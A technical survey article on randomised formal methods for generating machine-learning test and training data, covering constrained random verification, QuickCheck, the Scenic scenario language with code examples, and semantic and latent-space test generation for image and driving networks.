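# Randomised formal methods for generating machine-learning training and test data

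## Background: generating machine-learning data under formal constraints

Randomised formal methods are algorithms that generate random inputs for a system while obeying a formal specification, a mathematical statement that a computer can check. In machine learning, the inputs go to a learned component, a part of the system trained on data, such as a neural network that detects cars in camera images. Engineers can test the component on the generated inputs or add them to its training data. The specification fixes which inputs are legal, how closely they must resemble real ones, and how the generator must spread its choices among them. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry proposed the approach in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017; first version July 2016), drawing on formal verification and several decades of random testing of circuits and programs.

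### What a verifier takes in and gives out

Formal verification is the attempt to prove, by algorithm, that a system meets its specification. Seshia and colleagues describe a procedure that takes a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ that the system should have. It outputs "yes" if S satisfies Φ in E, and "no" otherwise. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which Φ fails. Some tools also provide a proof with a "yes".

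The usual example in this field is an automatic emergency braking system, which *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) models in detail. A camera at the front of a car feeds images to a neural network, which reports obstacles, and a controller brakes according to the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle. S consists of the camera, the network, the controller and the parts of the car it controls. E contains the other vehicles, the pedestrians, the objects on the road and the driver. The paper's Φ requires the car to stay more than five metres from the obstacle ahead. In signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time, one can write this as G(d > 5), where d is the distance in metres and G means "at every moment". A counterexample would be a simulated drive in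 which the network misses a stationary lorry and the car ends up four metres behind it.

SAT and SMT solvers do much of the searching in formal verification. A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. Given "(a or b) and not a", it returns a = false, b = true. An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic and other kinds of data, such as "speed > 10 and distance < 2 × speed". To check a circuit over a fixed number of steps, a verification tool writes a single formula that is true exactly when the circuit follows its design, the environment stays within E, and Φ fails. Any solution is a counterexample. If no solution exists, the answer is "yes" for runs of that length. Solvers can also generate test cases, which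 matters more here. Given only a description of the legal inputs, a solver returns one of them.

Proving the braking system correct is infeasible. A single colour frame of 1000 by 600 pixels can take 256^(1000×600×3) forms, a number with more than four million digits. Dreossi and colleagues write that for systems with such components and complicated physical dynamics, "one cannot expect to prove system correctness". Engineers can still search simulated runs for a counterexample, and Seshia and colleagues count such a search as formal verification if it works from a formal specification. Engineers must then decide which inputs to simulate, a problem hardware engineers had long experience with.

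### Random tests for circuits

A hardware engineer can write tests by hand, each with fixed inputs aimed at a particular behaviour. In constrained random verification, the engineer instead specifies conditions on the inputs, and a solver draws random values that meet them. *Open-Source Verification with Chisel and Scala* (2021) describes an arithmetic unit with a five-bit instruction code. Five bits allow 32 patterns and the unit uses only 20, so without constraints, about three-eighths of the generated tests would use invalid codes. In SystemVerilog, a language for describing and testing hardware, the engineer marks the field with the keyword "rand", states the permitted values under "constraint", and calls "randomize" for each new test. The 12 unused codes may still be worth testing separately, since the unit must handle them if they occur.

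Generating random data under formal constraints was routine in the chip industry before anyone proposed it for machine learning. Kitchen and Kuehlmann (2007), in *Stimulus generation for constrained random simulation*, called it the main workhorse of hardware verification, and *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator* (2014) still describes it as the predominant industrial approach. Kitchen and Kuehlmann say its efficiency depends on the speed of the solver and the distribution of the solutions it returns.

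The standard choice is the uniform distribution, in which every legal input has the same probability. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018) argues that nobody knows beforehand where the bugs are, so each legal input is as likely to expose one as any other. Engineers who do know something about the bugs use other distributions. At IBM, for instance, the teams that generated test programs for processors combined strict rules with experts' hints, such as making 30 percent of all additions come to exactly zero, because specialists expected errors there. Uniform sampling is also computationally hard. *A Scalable and Nearly Uniform Generator of SAT Witnesses* (2013) cites evidence that drawing solutions uniformly is harder than finding a single one, and researchers have developed specialised sampling algorithms to deal with this.

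Choosing inputs uniformly does not guarantee a uniform choice of behaviours either. *On Uniformly Sampling Traces of a Transition System (Extended Version)* (Chakraborty, Shrotri and Vardi, 2020) illustrates this with a circuit that has four states and reads one bit at each step. In four steps from its starting state, the circuit can pass through seven different sequences of states. If a fair coin decides every input bit, two of them have probability 1/16 each, three have 1/8 and two have 1/4, whereas a uniform choice would give each 1/7. Weighting the coin differently in each state does not make the probabilities equal. The same problem occurs on a larger scale in the braking system, where an even spread of starting positions for the cars need not produce an even spread of drives.

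### One declared property in place of many tests

In software, the best-known tool of this kind is QuickCheck, which Claessen and Hughes (2000) wrote for Haskell. The programmer states a property that the program should have, and QuickCheck tests it on random inputs, 100 by default, and prints a counterexample if it finds one.

Suppose a programmer has written a function, insert, that puts a number into a list already in ascending order. To test it by hand, she would choose cases (put 3 into the list 1, 5; put 3 into an empty list) and write down the right answer to each. With QuickCheck, she writes one line stating that for every number x and every list L, if L is in order, then L is still in order after insert has put x into it. The "if" part constrains the inputs, and the "then" part checks the output. QuickCheck generates random lists, discards those that are out of order, and stops once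 it has 100 that qualify or has tried 1,000 candidates. The check is only partial, because a broken function that always returned an empty list would pass it, an empty list being in order.

Claessen and Hughes ran this test, and insert passed all 100 cases. They then had the tool count the trivial cases and found that 43 of the lists were empty. In another run, 49 lists were empty, 32 had one element, and only 19 had more. The constraint caused this imbalance. Every list with no elements or one element is in order, but only about half of two-element lists are, and a random arrangement of n different numbers is in order with probability 1/n!, which is 1 in 120 for five numbers. It is easy to write a faulty insert that works on lists of up to one element, and only those 19 tests could have caught it. A custom generator solves the problem by building ordered lists directly, so that the tool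 discards nothing and the programmer controls how long the lists are.

They had the same problem with a harder program, which matches logical terms against each other. Every property passed, but over 95 percent of the tests that met the constraint were of one easy type. A custom generator reduced that share to between 20 and 25 percent. They also report that the errors they found were split roughly evenly between the generators, the specifications and the programs under test. Constraints written for a neural network's inputs will probably need debugging too.

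The method spread well beyond Haskell. By 2020 programmers had rewritten Claessen and Hughes's tool for around 40 languages.

### The proposal for machine learning

The October 2017 version of the proposal by Seshia and colleagues starts with perturbations, which are changes to an existing input. Let f be a classifier that assigns a label f(x) to an input x, where x is a list of n numbers such as the pixel values of an image. The task is to find a change r for which f(x) ≠ f(x + r), ideally a single r that changes the label of many examples. Researchers had recently shown that changes too slight for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image, which explains the choice of problem.

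The perturbation r cannot be arbitrary. If r turns a picture of a lorry into a picture of an empty road, the label should change, and the inequality does not indicate an error. Seshia and colleagues therefore ask for "legal" perturbations, which produce legal inputs that look realistic. They add that the generated examples might have to follow a prescribed distribution to guarantee that a learning algorithm converges to the true concept. To meet these demands together, they suggest control improvisation, the problem of building a random generator that obeys a hard constraint on every input, a soft constraint that keeps the inputs similar to real examples, and a randomness requirement on the inputs' probabilities.

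The 2020 revision of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) drops the perturbation r and poses the problem as the design of a whole data set. Legality now means that examples are well formed "according to the application semantics". Realism, previously part of the idea of a legal perturbation, is now a separate requirement, alongside the one on distribution. The revision also calls for control over the data set's size and diversity. The new problem is much more demanding than the original. A perturbed photograph keeps most of the photograph's realism, whereas a scene composed entirely by a program is only as realistic as its constraints make it. In exchange, the engineer can generate situations that nobody has photographed.

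The 2022 restatement of the proposal uses almost the same words but is firmer. The 2020 text says that one "might" want constraints on realism and distribution, while the 2022 text treats realism constraints as necessary and distribution constraints as typically necessary. The 2017, 2020 and 2022 texts all describe the theory of control improvisation as "still in its infancy", with work on its computational complexity and on efficient algorithms only beginning. Practice had moved faster than the theory. The 2020 revision of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* reports that the group's open-source tools, including Scenic, a language for describing random scenes, had already been used on industrial-scale driving and aerospace systems.

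### Why ordinary test generation falls short

Hardware and software testers already had constraints, random generators and some control over distribution, but their methods mostly lacked a way to make the generated data realistic. They had less need of it. The insert function should work on every ordered list, so a failure is a bug even on a list that no user would ever type. A neural network for road scenes does not have to handle every possible image. If it misreads an image of a lorry hovering upside down over the motorway, its designers learn little about the safety of the car. Yet nobody has a formula that separates realistic road scenes from unrealistic ones. Even a formal definition of each type of road user would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible", according to *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*.

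When circuit verifiers don't fully know the environment, they often make the environment model E too permissive, so that it includes every possible behaviour and some impossible ones. Seshia and colleagues expect that doing this for traffic would produce so many spurious bug reports that the results would be useless. If E lets any other car swerve into any position at any moment, a crash is always possible, whatever the braking system does.

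An input is legal if it satisfies the written hard constraints, and valid if a competent person would judge that it belongs to the task. For the arithmetic unit, the two coincide because its designers decided which 20 codes count. For road scenes, the constraints can admit invalid inputs or exclude valid ones. A loose set of constraints admits the hovering lorry. Requiring every vehicle to stand on its wheels excludes that lorry, but it also excludes one that has overturned in an accident, and an emergency braking system should stop for an overturned lorry.

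The distribution of generated data matters more for machine learning than for ordinary software testing. A software test can reveal a bug whatever else is in the test suite, so a poor distribution mainly delays the discovery, as it would have done with insert. A learned component's behaviour depends on the whole collection of training examples. If lorries appear only in daylight in ten thousand generated scenes, a network trained on them may do badly at night, even though each scene is legal and realistic. Measured failure rates also depend on the distribution. If half of the generated scenes contain fog, the measured rate applies only to a world that is foggy half the time, so the uniform distribution is no longer a harmless default. Claessen and Hughes had already observed that random testing works best when test data follow the distribution of actual data. They let the programmer choose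 the distribution because nobody knows what the actual data will be for reusable code. Engineers who build a braking system can at least record real traffic, although recordings contain few examples of the rare events that worry them most.

An error by the network does not always make the car fail. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) object that most methods for finding misclassified inputs ignore the system around the network. If the network misses a lorry 200 metres away but detects it in the next frame, the car still stops in time and Φ holds. If it misses the lorry at 20 metres, the car may well hit it. The two images may differ in almost every pixel, but the difference that matters is a single number, the distance to the lorry, so Dreossi and colleagues propose searching over changes in what a scene contains.

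## Choosing the space to sample from

Before an engineer can write a constraint or draw a sample, she has to decide which quantities to randomise. For a network that reads camera images, she can randomise the pixels, a scene description that a renderer turns into an image, or the latent code of a generative model trained to produce such images. Her choice determines which constraints she can write and which failures her tests can reveal.

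### Raw inputs

Some raw inputs are easy to sample. The arithmetic unit's designers could list its legal codes, and each column in a table of loan applications, such as age or income, has a meaning that a constraint can refer to. Images are harder to sample because a pixel value means almost nothing by itself.

Each of the braking system's 256^(1000×600×3) possible frames is a list of 1.8 million values. A uniform sampler picks each value independently, so it produces coloured static. Suppose a legal frame had to meet only one condition, a patch of bright sky 10 pixels square in which all 300 values lie in the upper half of the range. Even static with a slightly brighter patch would meet this condition. Each value lies in the upper half with probability 1/2, so a random frame meets the condition with probability 2^-300, or about 1 in 2 × 10^90. A machine producing a billion frames a second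 since the Big Bang would have made fewer than 10^27 frames.

A solver could enforce the patch condition directly instead of relying on random samples to meet it, but nobody can write down the other conditions. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) considers the example of defining "in the same lane" over pixels, where the formula would have to cover solid, dashed and double lines, worn paint, curves, and every kind of lighting.

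In pixel space, an engineer can constrain the size of a perturbation to a real photograph, so that the new image is valid because the original was. This takes little compute and needs no simulator, but it only produces images almost identical to ones she already has. A bound tight enough to keep the image realistic is too tight to move a lorry into the next lane.

### Scene parameters and the renderer

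Dreossi and colleagues proposed searching a "semantic modification space" instead. Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) generalised the idea in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*. They define a semantic feature space Θ, where each point θ lists meaningful quantities such as the position and colour of objects, the camera's pose, the lighting and the weather. A renderer R turns θ into an image x = R(θ), and the network F turns x into an output.

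For the braking system, ten numbers might be enough: the lorry's distance, sideways offset, heading, model and colour, the camera's height and tilt, the sun's elevation, the cloud cover and the density of the fog. With ten settings for each, there are 10^10 scenes, and nearly all of them look like a lorry on a road. Constraints also become short enough for a solver to handle easily. For example, the lorry is in the car's own lane if its offset is less than 1.5 metres. Scenic and similar languages sample from this space.

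The choice of parameters also fixes what "uniform" means. If the lorry's distance is uniform between 5 and 205 metres, the lorry is within 55 metres in only a quarter of the scenes. An engineer might prefer to make the lorry's apparent width uniform, since that is closer to what the camera records. Apparent width is proportional to one over the distance, so the lorry would then be within 55 metres in 93 percent of the scenes, over the same range of distances. Both samplers are uniform, but testing the same network with each would give very different failure rates.

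The drawback of this approach is that it needs a renderer that accepts every legal combination of parameters, produces images in the real camera's format, and reproduces the visual details the network relies on, including shadows, reflections and sensor noise. An ordinary renderer returns only an image, so the engineer has to sample scenes and see which ones cause errors. A differentiable renderer also provides derivatives, which describe how each pixel would change if a parameter changed slightly. The engineer can use the chain rule to combine these with the network's derivatives and find out whether turning the lorry by a degree or lowering the sun would increase the network's error. The search changes the parameters slightly in the direction that increases the error most, renders the scene again, and repeats until the network's answer changes.

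Jain and colleagues look for the smallest change π to the scene parameters θ for which F(R(θ + π)) ≠ F(R(θ)). Methods designed for attacking pixels can then be used with θ in place of x. "Smallest" is hard to define because rotation and fog density have no common unit, and they concede that one distance function may not suit all the parameters.

They tested an image classifier, VGG-16, on rendered models of aeroplanes, buses and ten other kinds of object. It classified 98.6 percent of ordinary renderings correctly, but only 48.5 percent after the most effective gradient search. Random rotations of up to 0.3 radians (17 degrees) reduced accuracy to 83.0 percent. Undirected sampling over a wider range, with evenly spread rotations of up to 0.75 radians, reduced accuracy to 27.4 percent, but it needed about five times as many trials as the gradient search to find each effective counterexample.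 Thirty people who looked at images from the gradient search named the object correctly 98 percent of the time, and rated the realism of the changes 6.35 out of 10 on average.

Using gradients reduces the number of trials, but the engineer needs access to the network's internals and no longer samples scenes at random. A directed search collects failures near its starting points, so its failure rate does not estimate how often the network fails across all scenes.

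No search of Θ, directed or random, can find a failure whose cause is missing from Θ. If no parameter allows for dirt on the lens or an overturned lorry, no test will include either. Poor rendering, by contrast, causes failures that exist only in simulation, such as when a network misreads fog that looks unlike any real fog. Only separate experiments can show whether a simulated failure also happens on the road.

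### Requirements in place of a renderer

Many tasks lack a good simulator but have plenty of images. RBT4DNN (requirements-based testing of deep neural networks) uses a text-to-image model as the renderer and words as the scene parameters. It starts from requirements of the form "if precondition, then the component shall postcondition". One requirement is that if a vehicle is within ten metres, in front and in the same lane, the component shall not accelerate.

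Mozumder and colleagues derived this requirement from Virginia's law against following too closely. They made the precondition narrower than the law and the postcondition more lenient (the component need not brake), so that anything that violates the requirement should also violate the law. This is a sensible way to specify part of a task that nobody can specify completely. However, the example has a small flaw at low speeds. Below 18 kilometres an hour, a car covers less than ten metres in two seconds, so a driver creeping forward in a queue can violate the requirement while keeping the two-second gap that the state's driving manual recommends.

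The method has four steps:

1. **Label the existing images with glossary terms.** The glossary is a fixed list of phrases, such as "within 10 meters" and "in the same lane", from which all preconditions are built. For handwritten digits, a program measures thickness, slant and height and converts the numbers into terms like "very thick". For driving scenes, the labels come from a scene graph, a network of objects and relations. If the car is in lane 1, lane 2 is left of lane 1, and another car is in lane 2, then that car is "in the lane to the left". For faces and animals, a model that answers questions about pictures says yes or no to each term.
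2. **Fine-tune a generator for each requirement.** The generator is Flux, a diffusion model with 12 billion parameters, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps guided by a text. The training set consists of the images that satisfy the precondition, each captioned with it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes Flux's own parameters and trains a small set of additional ones, which took between 52 and 83 minutes on average, depending on the data set.
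3. **Sample.** Fresh noise and the text of the precondition give a new image each time.
4. **Check the output.** The postcondition serves as the test oracle, the rule that decides whether an output is correct. In the example, the network fails if it outputs a positive acceleration. Nobody has to label the new image, provided that it really satisfies the precondition.

Mozumder and colleagues first tried Flux without the fine-tuning, prompting it with the precondition and a description of a camera mounted at the top of a windscreen. The images seemed to match the prompt, but some showed cars driving towards the camera, and the camera's vertical angle varied between images. A driving network that fails on such an image may be failing only because the camera position is unfamiliar.

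Mozumder and colleagues wrote 23 requirements over four data sets: six for handwritten digits (MNIST), six for faces (CelebA-HQ), seven for driving (SGSM) and four for animals (ImageNet). The main results cover the 19 requirements for the first three data sets. On average, 91.9 percent of the generated images satisfied their preconditions, according to classifiers that are about 94.5 percent accurate. Driving was the hardest, at 82.3 percent, with individual requirements ranging from 65 to 97 percent. To measure realism, they used the kernel inception distance, which compares generated images with real training images and is lower when they are more alike. For driving it averaged 0.038, against 0.176 for prompting alone. For faces, fine-tuning on automatic labels improved it by only 1.3 percent, probably because Flux had already been trained on many faces.

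For diversity, they compared how often each glossary term occurred in the generated images and in the training images that satisfied the same precondition. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, was between 0.023 and 0.048 for the driving requirements, and between 0.071 and 0.296 for plain prompting. A low divergence means the generator reproduces the variety of the training data, so if the training images contain no overturned lorries, a generator that never produces one can still score zero.

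The generated tests produced failures for 17 of the 19 requirements, but some of the failures had little to do with the network. Tests of the requirement to slow down at a red or yellow light failed very often, but the failing images showed lights far down the road, so the requirement needed a distance limit. Another requirement was that the car accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was within ten metres ahead. The researchers inspected 30 failures and all of them showed a vehicle within ten metres, so not accelerating was correct. They removed training images with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead and fine-tuned again. Only one of 1,000 new tests then failed, and that image also showed a vehicle within ten metres. Other failures were genuine, such as when the classifier labelled faces with clearly visible glasses as having none. Claessen and Hughes had found the same mixture of faulty generators,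 specifications and programs when using QuickCheck.

The paper's estimated false-positive rates, all below 11.5 percent, are shares of all tests, including those the network passed. For the green-light requirement, the rate was 11.3 percent even though every failure the researchers inspected was a false positive.

RBT4DNN also still needs a simulator for driving. The SGSM images come from the CARLA simulator, and the method labels them using scene graphs. An engineer with only road photographs would need another way to determine whether a car is seven metres away and in the same lane.

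### Latent spaces

Most generative models build an image from a list of numbers, and the set of all such lists is the model's latent space. An engineer can draw points in this space from a simple distribution, usually the normal distribution, and nearly every point gives a plausible image of the kind the model was trained on. But the coordinates do not correspond to named properties of the scene, so she cannot write "the lorry is in my lane" as a condition on them. She can specify a class of object or sample near a known point.

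She can also stay close to the average. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco studied this with StyleGAN, an image generator whose latent points can be pulled towards their mean w̄ by the rule

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and smaller values give more typical, less varied images. For each setting, they searched for 25 images on which a classifier changed its answer, and two assessors judged whether each image still showed the intended class. For handwritten digits, 11 of the 25 were valid at ψ = 1, 20 at ψ = 0.6 and 17 at ψ = 0.5. Diversity, measured as the average perceptual distance between valid images, was 0.194, 0.152 and 0.143 at these settings. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the number of valid images rose from 13 to 17 at ψ = 0.6. For pictures of clothing, at least 23 were valid at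 every fixed setting.

Merabishvili and colleagues also tried lowering ψ separately for each starting point, only as far as necessary. For digits, this found 15 valid failures from 161 starting points, compared with 20 from 455 at a fixed ψ of 0.6. For CIFAR-10, it did worse than a fixed ψ of 0.5, finding 13 from 255 compared with 16 from 118. The samples are small, and the results give no reason to expect one setting to work for every data set.

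Other methods start from a real image. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, encode it as a latent point, pick an image of a different class, and move part of the way towards that image's latent point. They then replace the result with the nearest codes the model has learned and decode it. With the same budget, they found 2,982 failures in a digit classifier, compared with 2,451 and 322 for two earlier latent-space methods. They count a failure whenever the classifier's answer changes. If an image of an 8 is moved towards a 3, the changed answer may be correct, so they do not treat such changes as definite errors. They stop halfway because beyond that point the images increasingly resemble the other class.

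Gradients work in this setting too, since a diffusion model is differentiable. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small trainable network to a frozen diffusion model and adjusts it, one test at a time, until the image makes the classifier fail. On ImageNet this took about 25 evaluations of the classifier per test, compared with about 2,500 for Mimicry, an earlier search method. Running time fell much less (from 109 seconds to 94 for one of the classifiers) because each gradient has to pass back through the whole diffusion process. In a survey with 20 valid responses, people judged that 79 percent of the images still showed the original object, compared with 29 percent for Mimicry and 46 percent for a second baseline. About a fifth of the new method's images therefore did not clearly count as classifier errors.

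Newer image-editing models restore some of the control that latent coordinates lack. In *SeFaR*, a follow-up to RBT4DNN, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) start with images on which a network meets its requirement and ask an editing model to change only one feature that should not matter, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead. According to automatic checks, 93.4 percent of the edited images still satisfied the precondition, and on average 16.3 percent of the tests exposed a failure. The driving network should not accelerate towards a vehicle within ten metres, but it failed in 39.7 percent of the tests in which that vehicle was changed to green.

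The user supplies a tree of features to vary, and a second model compares the original images with the failing ones and describes the differences, so the search can discover causes that nobody listed. It found that teal vehicles also caused failures, though teal was not in the tree. It can also test conditions absent from the original data. A network that finds large rocks in photographs from Mars rovers failed on 2.4 percent of images with an added dust storm, which none of the available photographs showed. Mozumder and colleagues regard this kind of variation as the main thing simulators miss. However, the storm's accuracy depends on the editing model, and it cannot be checked against the rover photographs because none of them contains a storm.

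### Matching the space to the task

A scenario program can guarantee that every scene obeys its constraints and is drawn from a known distribution, which no learned generator described here can do. The guarantee applies to the scene description, so its value for the final images depends on how accurately the renderer reproduces that description.

| Kind of data | Simulator available? | Guarantee wanted | Space to sample |
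|---|---|---|---|
| Codes, records or tables in which every field has a meaning | Not needed | Every input legal, known distribution | The raw input |
| Images or other sensor data from physical scenes | Yes | Every scene legal, known distribution over scenes | Scene parameters |
| The same | Yes, and differentiable | Failures found in few trials, no known distribution over scenes | Scene parameters, with gradient search |
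| Images with reliable labels for the features that matter | No | Most inputs satisfy a stated precondition (91.9 percent on average in RBT4DNN) | Text prompts to a generator fine-tuned for each requirement |
| Images already known to satisfy a requirement | No | Most edits preserve the precondition (93.4 percent on average in SeFaR) | Named features, changed by an editing model |
| Images with class labels only | No | Plausible inputs, which people must check for validity | The latent space of a generative model |
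| Any numerical data with real examples | No | Every input within a fixed distance of a real one | Small changes to the raw input |

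## Writing down which inputs are legal

An engineer who randomises scene parameters has to state which combinations are legal, because most aren't. If 12 cars take random positions and headings, some will face sideways and others will overlap. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to motivate a language, also called Scenic, that can describe realistic heavy traffic in about 20 lines. Each run of a Scenic program makes random choices and produces one scene, so the program defines a probability distribution over scenes.

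### A scenario program for the braking system

The program below puts a stationary lorry in front of the braking system's car. It uses the driving simulator CARLA and is written in Scenic 3, which Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues (2023) presented in *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0*.

```
param map = localPath('Town04.xodr')
param carla_map = 'Town04'
model scenic.simulators.carla.model

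ego = new Car
lorry = new Truck ahead of ego by Range(10, 80),
    facing Range(-5, 5) deg relative to roadDirection

require lorry in ego.lane
```

The first three lines load a map and a library for the simulator. The library defines the region that counts as road, the direction of traffic at each point on it, and classes such as `Car`. The name `ego` marks the car whose camera supplies the images. The program gives this car no position, so the default for its class places it at a uniformly random point on the road, facing along it.

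`Range(10, 80)` draws the lorry's distance uniformly from between 10 and 80 metres. The words `ahead of ego by` set the gap between the two vehicles, so the position of the lorry's centre depends on its length, which depends on the model. Scenic works out the order in which to compute these values. The next line turns the lorry up to five degrees away from the direction of the road. Without `relative to roadDirection`, the program would still run, but every lorry would face within five degrees of north, whichever way the road went.

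The last line is a hard constraint. A point straight ahead of the car may lie in another lane if the road bends, and `require` excludes those scenes.

Scenic also applies some rules that the engineer doesn't write. In the 2020 version, every object had to lie inside the permitted area, overlap no other object, and be visible from the ego car. The default viewing distance was 50 metres, so unless the library set a longer one for cars, the visibility rule would have prevented the program from ever producing a lorry 70 metres away, even though `Range(10, 80)` allows it. Version 3 no longer requires visibility by default, according to Scenic's release notes. It also checks that the whole object lies inside a region. Earlier versions checked only the corners, so they could accept a long lorry on a tight bend with all four corners on the road but its middle overhanging the kerb.

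A scene is only the starting position for a simulation. To constrain what happens afterwards, the engineer can add temporal rules:

```
other = new Car with behavior FollowLaneBehavior()

require always (distance from other to ego) > 30
require eventually (distance from lorry to ego) < 40
```

The first line adds a second car that drives along its lane. The `always` rule keeps this car at least 30 metres away at every time step, so that the lorry is the only obstacle. The `eventually` rule requires the tested car to come within 40 metres of the lorry at some point. Unlike `by`, `distance` measures between the centres of the vehicles. For a lorry 8 metres long and a car 4.5 metres long, 40 metres between centres leaves a gap of about 34 metres.

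If a simulation breaks an `always` or `eventually` rule, Scenic discards it and starts again with a new scene. According to comments in its source code, Scenic checks a simple `always` rule on the starting scene, before any simulation. It has to run a simulation to the end to find that an `eventually` rule is broken, because the condition could still come true at the last step.

More complicated rules, such as requiring two cars to enter a junction before a third, may need a monitor, a function that runs alongside the simulation and keeps track of what has happened. Scenic's *Statements Reference* notes that, since version 3.0, a program must start each monitor with `require monitor`. A monitor that the engineer defines but doesn't start enforces nothing. Library code can contain requirements too. In Fremont and colleagues' example, the lane-following behaviour requires its vehicle to stay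 on the road, and by default Scenic discards the simulation if the vehicle leaves it.

### What the program means

A Scenic program without requirements assigns a probability P(s) to each possible run s. Requirements remove the runs that violate them and scale up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. If R is the set of remaining runs, each run s in R has the new probability P(s)/P(R). In an example from Fremont and colleagues, x is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and adding `require x > 0.5` makes it uniform between 0.5 and 1.

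In that example the distribution stays uniform, but often it doesn't. Suppose half of the road is straight and half bends gently, so that on the bends a lorry more than 45 metres straight ahead ends up outside the lane. The requirement `lorry in ego.lane` then removes half of the scenes on bends, which leaves three-quarters of all scenes. Only a third of the remaining scenes are on bends, and only a third have the lorry more than 45 metres ahead. Both proportions were half before, and the program still contains `Range(10, 80)`. To avoid this, the engineer can use Scenic's `following roadDirection`, which measures the distance along the road and so keeps the lorry in the lane on bends.

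Temporal rules can distort a test's results as well as its inputs. In 100 simulated drives, for example, the car might get too close to the lorry in 10, come within 40 metres and stop safely in 60, and brake so early in the other 30 that it never comes within 40 metres. The failure rate is 10 percent, but the `eventually` rule discards the 30 cautious drives and raises the rate to 10 out of 70, or 14 percent. If a better braking system stopped the car earlier, the rule would discard even more of its successes. Rules about the starting scene and the other vehicles are less likely to distort the results, because they depend much less on how well the tested car drives.

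For the same reason, the property Φ (the car stays more than five metres from the obstacle) must not appear as a requirement. `require always` followed by Φ would discard exactly those runs in which the braking system fails, so the test would never find a failure. Fremont and colleagues keep the property separate from the requirements by connecting Scenic to VerifAI, a tool that checks the simulations for violations of a property the engineer states there.

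### Rules for text, code and tables

For text and program code, an engineer can start from a grammar, a set of rules for building strings out of smaller parts. A simple grammar for expressions might allow any value on either side of a plus sign. It would generate "1 + 2", but also "1 + true", which many compilers reject. The engineer therefore adds a constraint that both sides must be numbers. The generator must also record the type of each variable it declares so that it can apply the constraint to variables.

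Constraints on a table relate one column to another. In a table of loan applications, an age of 20 is plausible and so is a career of 30 years, but no applicant has both. The constraint "years in work ≤ age − 16" excludes this combination, but it also wrongly excludes an applicant who started work at 14. The constraint on the plus sign and the arithmetic unit's list of codes have no such exceptions.

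### How constraints go wrong

If the constraints are too loose, tests fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the component. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second when the simulation starts and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. It needs 15²/(2 × 7), or about 16 metres, to stop, and Φ requires another five. If the lorry starts less than 21 metres ahead, the car violates Φ whatever its software does. With starting gaps spread evenly between 10 and 80 metres, this happens in 16 percent of runs. An engineer who plots failures against starting gap will see them cluster at the shortest gaps.

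Constraints that are too tight are harder to notice, because the failures they exclude never appear. The program above allows the lorry to turn by only five degrees, so it never generates one that has skidded and come to rest across the lane. The default rule against overlap excludes a car wedged under a lorry's trailer, at least when the program represents both vehicles as boxes. Scenic lets the engineer switch this rule off for a particular object, but she must first think of a case that requires it.

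Ito and Azumi (2026), in *VAST*, measured the effect of tightening a scenario at a junction where buildings hide the crossing traffic. In the loose version, another vehicle started anywhere on its approach road and set off after a random delay. In the tight version, it started near the junction and set off as the tested car approached. Tightening raised the number of dangerous runs from 10 out of 25 to 20 out of 25 and cut the average time to find one from 260 seconds to 110. However, in all 20, the danger was that the two vehicles passed through the same point less than two seconds apart. Of the loose version's 10, four met only that condition, four met only a second condition, that the vehicles came within three seconds of colliding at their current speeds, and two met both. The counts are small, but they suggest that an engineer should keep some of the loose tests.

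Requirements can also exclude every scene. If a program specifies a lorry wider than its lane and requires the lorry to fit inside the lane, no scene qualifies. A requirement can also be possible but have probability zero, as when the program draws the lorry's distance from a continuous range and uses `require` to demand exactly 20 metres. Fremont and colleagues warn that their sampler, which keeps drawing scenes until one satisfies the requirements, then never stops. The engineer sees no error message and can't tell at first whether legal scenes are impossible or just rare. In their experiments, reasonable scenarios needed several hundred attempts at most, so a program that has made a million probably contains a mistake. The engineer can fix the second case by removing the requirement and placing the lorry 20 metres ahead directly.

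A combination of features can make no sense even when each feature is legal by itself. The scenario grammar in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) lists weather conditions and times of day separately and permits any pair, including "sunny" with "nighttime". An engineer can exclude bad pairs with a requirement, or draw weather and time together from a list of permitted pairs. Scenic also lets her use one random value in several places. If x is random, the two parts of the pair (x, x) are always equal, whereas two separate draws would almost never be equal. But outside the behaviours of moving objects, Scenic doesn't allow an "if" that depends on a random value, so she can't write "if it is raining, make the road wet".

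The last problem is a feature missing from the scene description, such as the tilt of an overturned lorry. The 2020 version of Scenic described an object's orientation with a single compass angle, which cannot represent tilt. Version 3 fixes this by giving objects a three-dimensional orientation. The simulator also limits which scenes can be generated. Fremont and colleagues used the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and their interface offered 13 models of car and 14 types of weather. They could vary a car's colour but not its shape, so they could not generate a dented car.

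### Getting constraints and generators automatically

Several research groups have tried to automate parts of this work. The three systems described next test ordinary software, including libraries for building neural networks, but not trained models.

An engineer who has already written the constraint as a function that returns true or false still needs a generator whose outputs satisfy it. *The Search for Constrained Random Generators* (Goldstein, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) derives the generator from the function with Palamedes, a library for the proof assistant Lean. Its main example is the binary search tree, in which every number to the left of a given number is smaller and every number to the right is larger. Almost no random tree with more than a few numbers is ordered this way.

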